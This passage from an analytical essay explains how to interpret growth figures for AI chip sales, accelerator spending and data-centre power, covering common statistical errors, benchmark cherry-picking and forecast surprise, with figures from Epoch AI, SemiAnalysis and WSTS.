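Growth of 2.5 times a year seems normal to an AI forecaster, but everyone else in the table would find it hard to believe. The forecaster should take the other rows seriously because they show what would have to happen for the trend to continue. The trend is unlikely to last until 2030 unless chips become much cheaper or AI revenue grows enormously.

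### What would change the verdict?

How to judge the 30% claim depends most on how much compute a dollar buys. Epoch AI finds that chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. At the 2024 rate of improvement, a 30% rise in spending would increase compute sales only 1.6-fold. At the 2025 rate, it would increase them 2.5-fold, which would not be a slowdown.

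SemiAnalysis's forecast is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It implies that a dollar of accelerator spending will buy about 49% more silicon in 2028 than in 2027, and another 49% more in 2029, as memory becomes cheaper and Nvidia's margins shrink. If better designs also got 20% more compute from the same area, a 30% rise in spending would buy 2.3 times as much compute. That would largely remove the AI forecaster's slowdown but make the grid planner's problem worse, because more chips need more power.

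Other results would matter to other people. An investor should worry more if cash flow grew only 15% a year, and a chip supplier if memory makers postponed their new factories. A grid planner should worry less if developers built mostly in other regions. It is best to write these conditions down before it is clear which way the evidence will go.

### Common errors

A high growth rate can reflect a small starting base. Chinese companies had about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI figures quoted in *Weekly*. That is growth of 375% in two years, but the increase of about 0.9 million is less than the world's chipmakers sold in an average month of 2025. The figures leave out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies use abroad, so the true increase was larger.

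When prices rise, revenue grows faster than the quantity sold. WSTS expects memory revenue to rise 345% in 2026. If average memory prices rose by the 270% that TrendForce expected for server memory, the amount of memory sold would grow only about 20%. Price increases also inflate growth in capital spending, but by less.

A category's share of growth can be mistaken for its share of the total. Memory accounts for about 78% of the growth in chip sales that WSTS forecasts for 2026, but 57% of sales. The gap can be much wider for a small category, such as data centres within electricity demand.

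Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them that year. Treating the cumulative total as annual sales would overstate annual sales by about half.

Growth in announced capacity should be compared with the capacity actually being completed. SemiAnalysis counted over half a terawatt of large projects waiting for American grid connections in December 2025 and over a terawatt some months later, so the queue had roughly doubled. But the United States completed nearly 6 GW of data centres in 2025, and at that pace a terawatt would take more than 160 years to build. SemiAnalysis considers the vast majority of the queue highly speculative.

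Dividing worldwide spending by one country's GDP can overstate the spending relative to that country's economy. SemiAnalysis expects buyers worldwide to spend $392 billion on accelerators in 2026, which is about 1.2% of American GDP but less than 0.4% of world output. If 72% of the chips go to the United States, in line with its share since 2022, the American part of the spending is about 0.9% of American GDP.

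### Can anyone pick the benchmark that suits them?

With so many benchmarks available, a writer can choose a conclusion first and then find a comparison that supports it. SemiAnalysis's November revision, for example, cut expected accelerator spending in 2030 by 40%, but silicon area by only 15% and the amount of high-bandwidth memory by 12%. The revisions also differ by supplier. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports a 66% cut to Nvidia's expected computing revenue in 2030 and no change in the number of chips Broadcom is expected to ship from 2026 to 2030. A writer could accurately quote the Nvidia figure to argue that the boom is ending, or the Broadcom figure to argue that nothing has changed.

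The usual advice is to choose the benchmark before seeing the result and to report several. Choosing in advance works well for a decision that comes up repeatedly. A utility could decide in January to plan a new line if signed contracts exceed 5% of its peak demand, then apply that rule regardless of news coverage. The unit and starting date should also be chosen in advance, since Epoch AI's growth rate for chip sales is 3.3-fold a year if the trend starts in 2022 but 2.5-fold if it starts in 2024.

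This remedy is weaker for commentators, who already know roughly what each comparison will show. They can still explain why their benchmark matters to a particular decision, and also report the benchmark that least supports their conclusion. Agreement among most of the benchmarks does not overrule the others. In the 30% case, growth is still a "slowdown" for the AI forecaster even though it is "very large" for the grid planner. The benchmarks also share much of their data, so an error in Epoch AI's sales estimates would affect several rows of the table.

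The objection is therefore strongest against a claim that the buildout is simply "huge" or "modest". It is much weaker against a claim that a specific load would exceed what a specific grid can connect by 2029, because anyone who disagrees can check the numbers.

### Surprise as a benchmark

Growth can also be large compared with what people expected. In December 2025 WSTS forecast that chip sales would rise 26.3% in 2026, and in June 2026 it raised this to 89.9%, according to 大山 (2026), in *存储市场今年将暴涨249.5%，但明年呢？*. By December 2026 the figure was 126.6%, which puts sales about 79% above the level the first forecast implied (2.266 ÷ 1.263 ≈ 1.79).

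Surprise matters because people build for the growth they expect. A factory owner who expects packaging demand to rise 80% can order the equipment in time, while an unexpected rise of 20% may cause a shortage. Share prices also respond more to surprises than to growth itself, because investors have already paid for the growth they expected.

The weakness of judging growth by surprise is that surprise depends on the forecaster as well as on what happens. At 30% growth a year, accelerator spending would reach $1.1 trillion in 2030. SemiAnalysis expected $1.53 trillion that year before it cut its forecast, according to 钛媒体's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元，降幅高达28%*. Growth of 30% would therefore have been below the early November forecast but above the one SemiAnalysis published 11 days later. It would be far above Omdia's 2025 forecast of 7% a year.

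A revised forecast may also contain little news. 大山 points out that chip sales in the first four months of 2026 were already 87.1% higher than a year earlier, so WSTS's June forecast of 89.9% growth mostly reflected growth that had already happened. Most of the later surprise was in memory revenue, which rose largely because of higher prices. To judge whether the world is getting more computing than expected, it is better to compare forecasts of compute or silicon area.

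It also helps to compare a miss with the forecaster's usual error. A result 20% above forecast is remarkable if the forecaster is normally within 5%, but not if the last three forecasts were each 50% too low.
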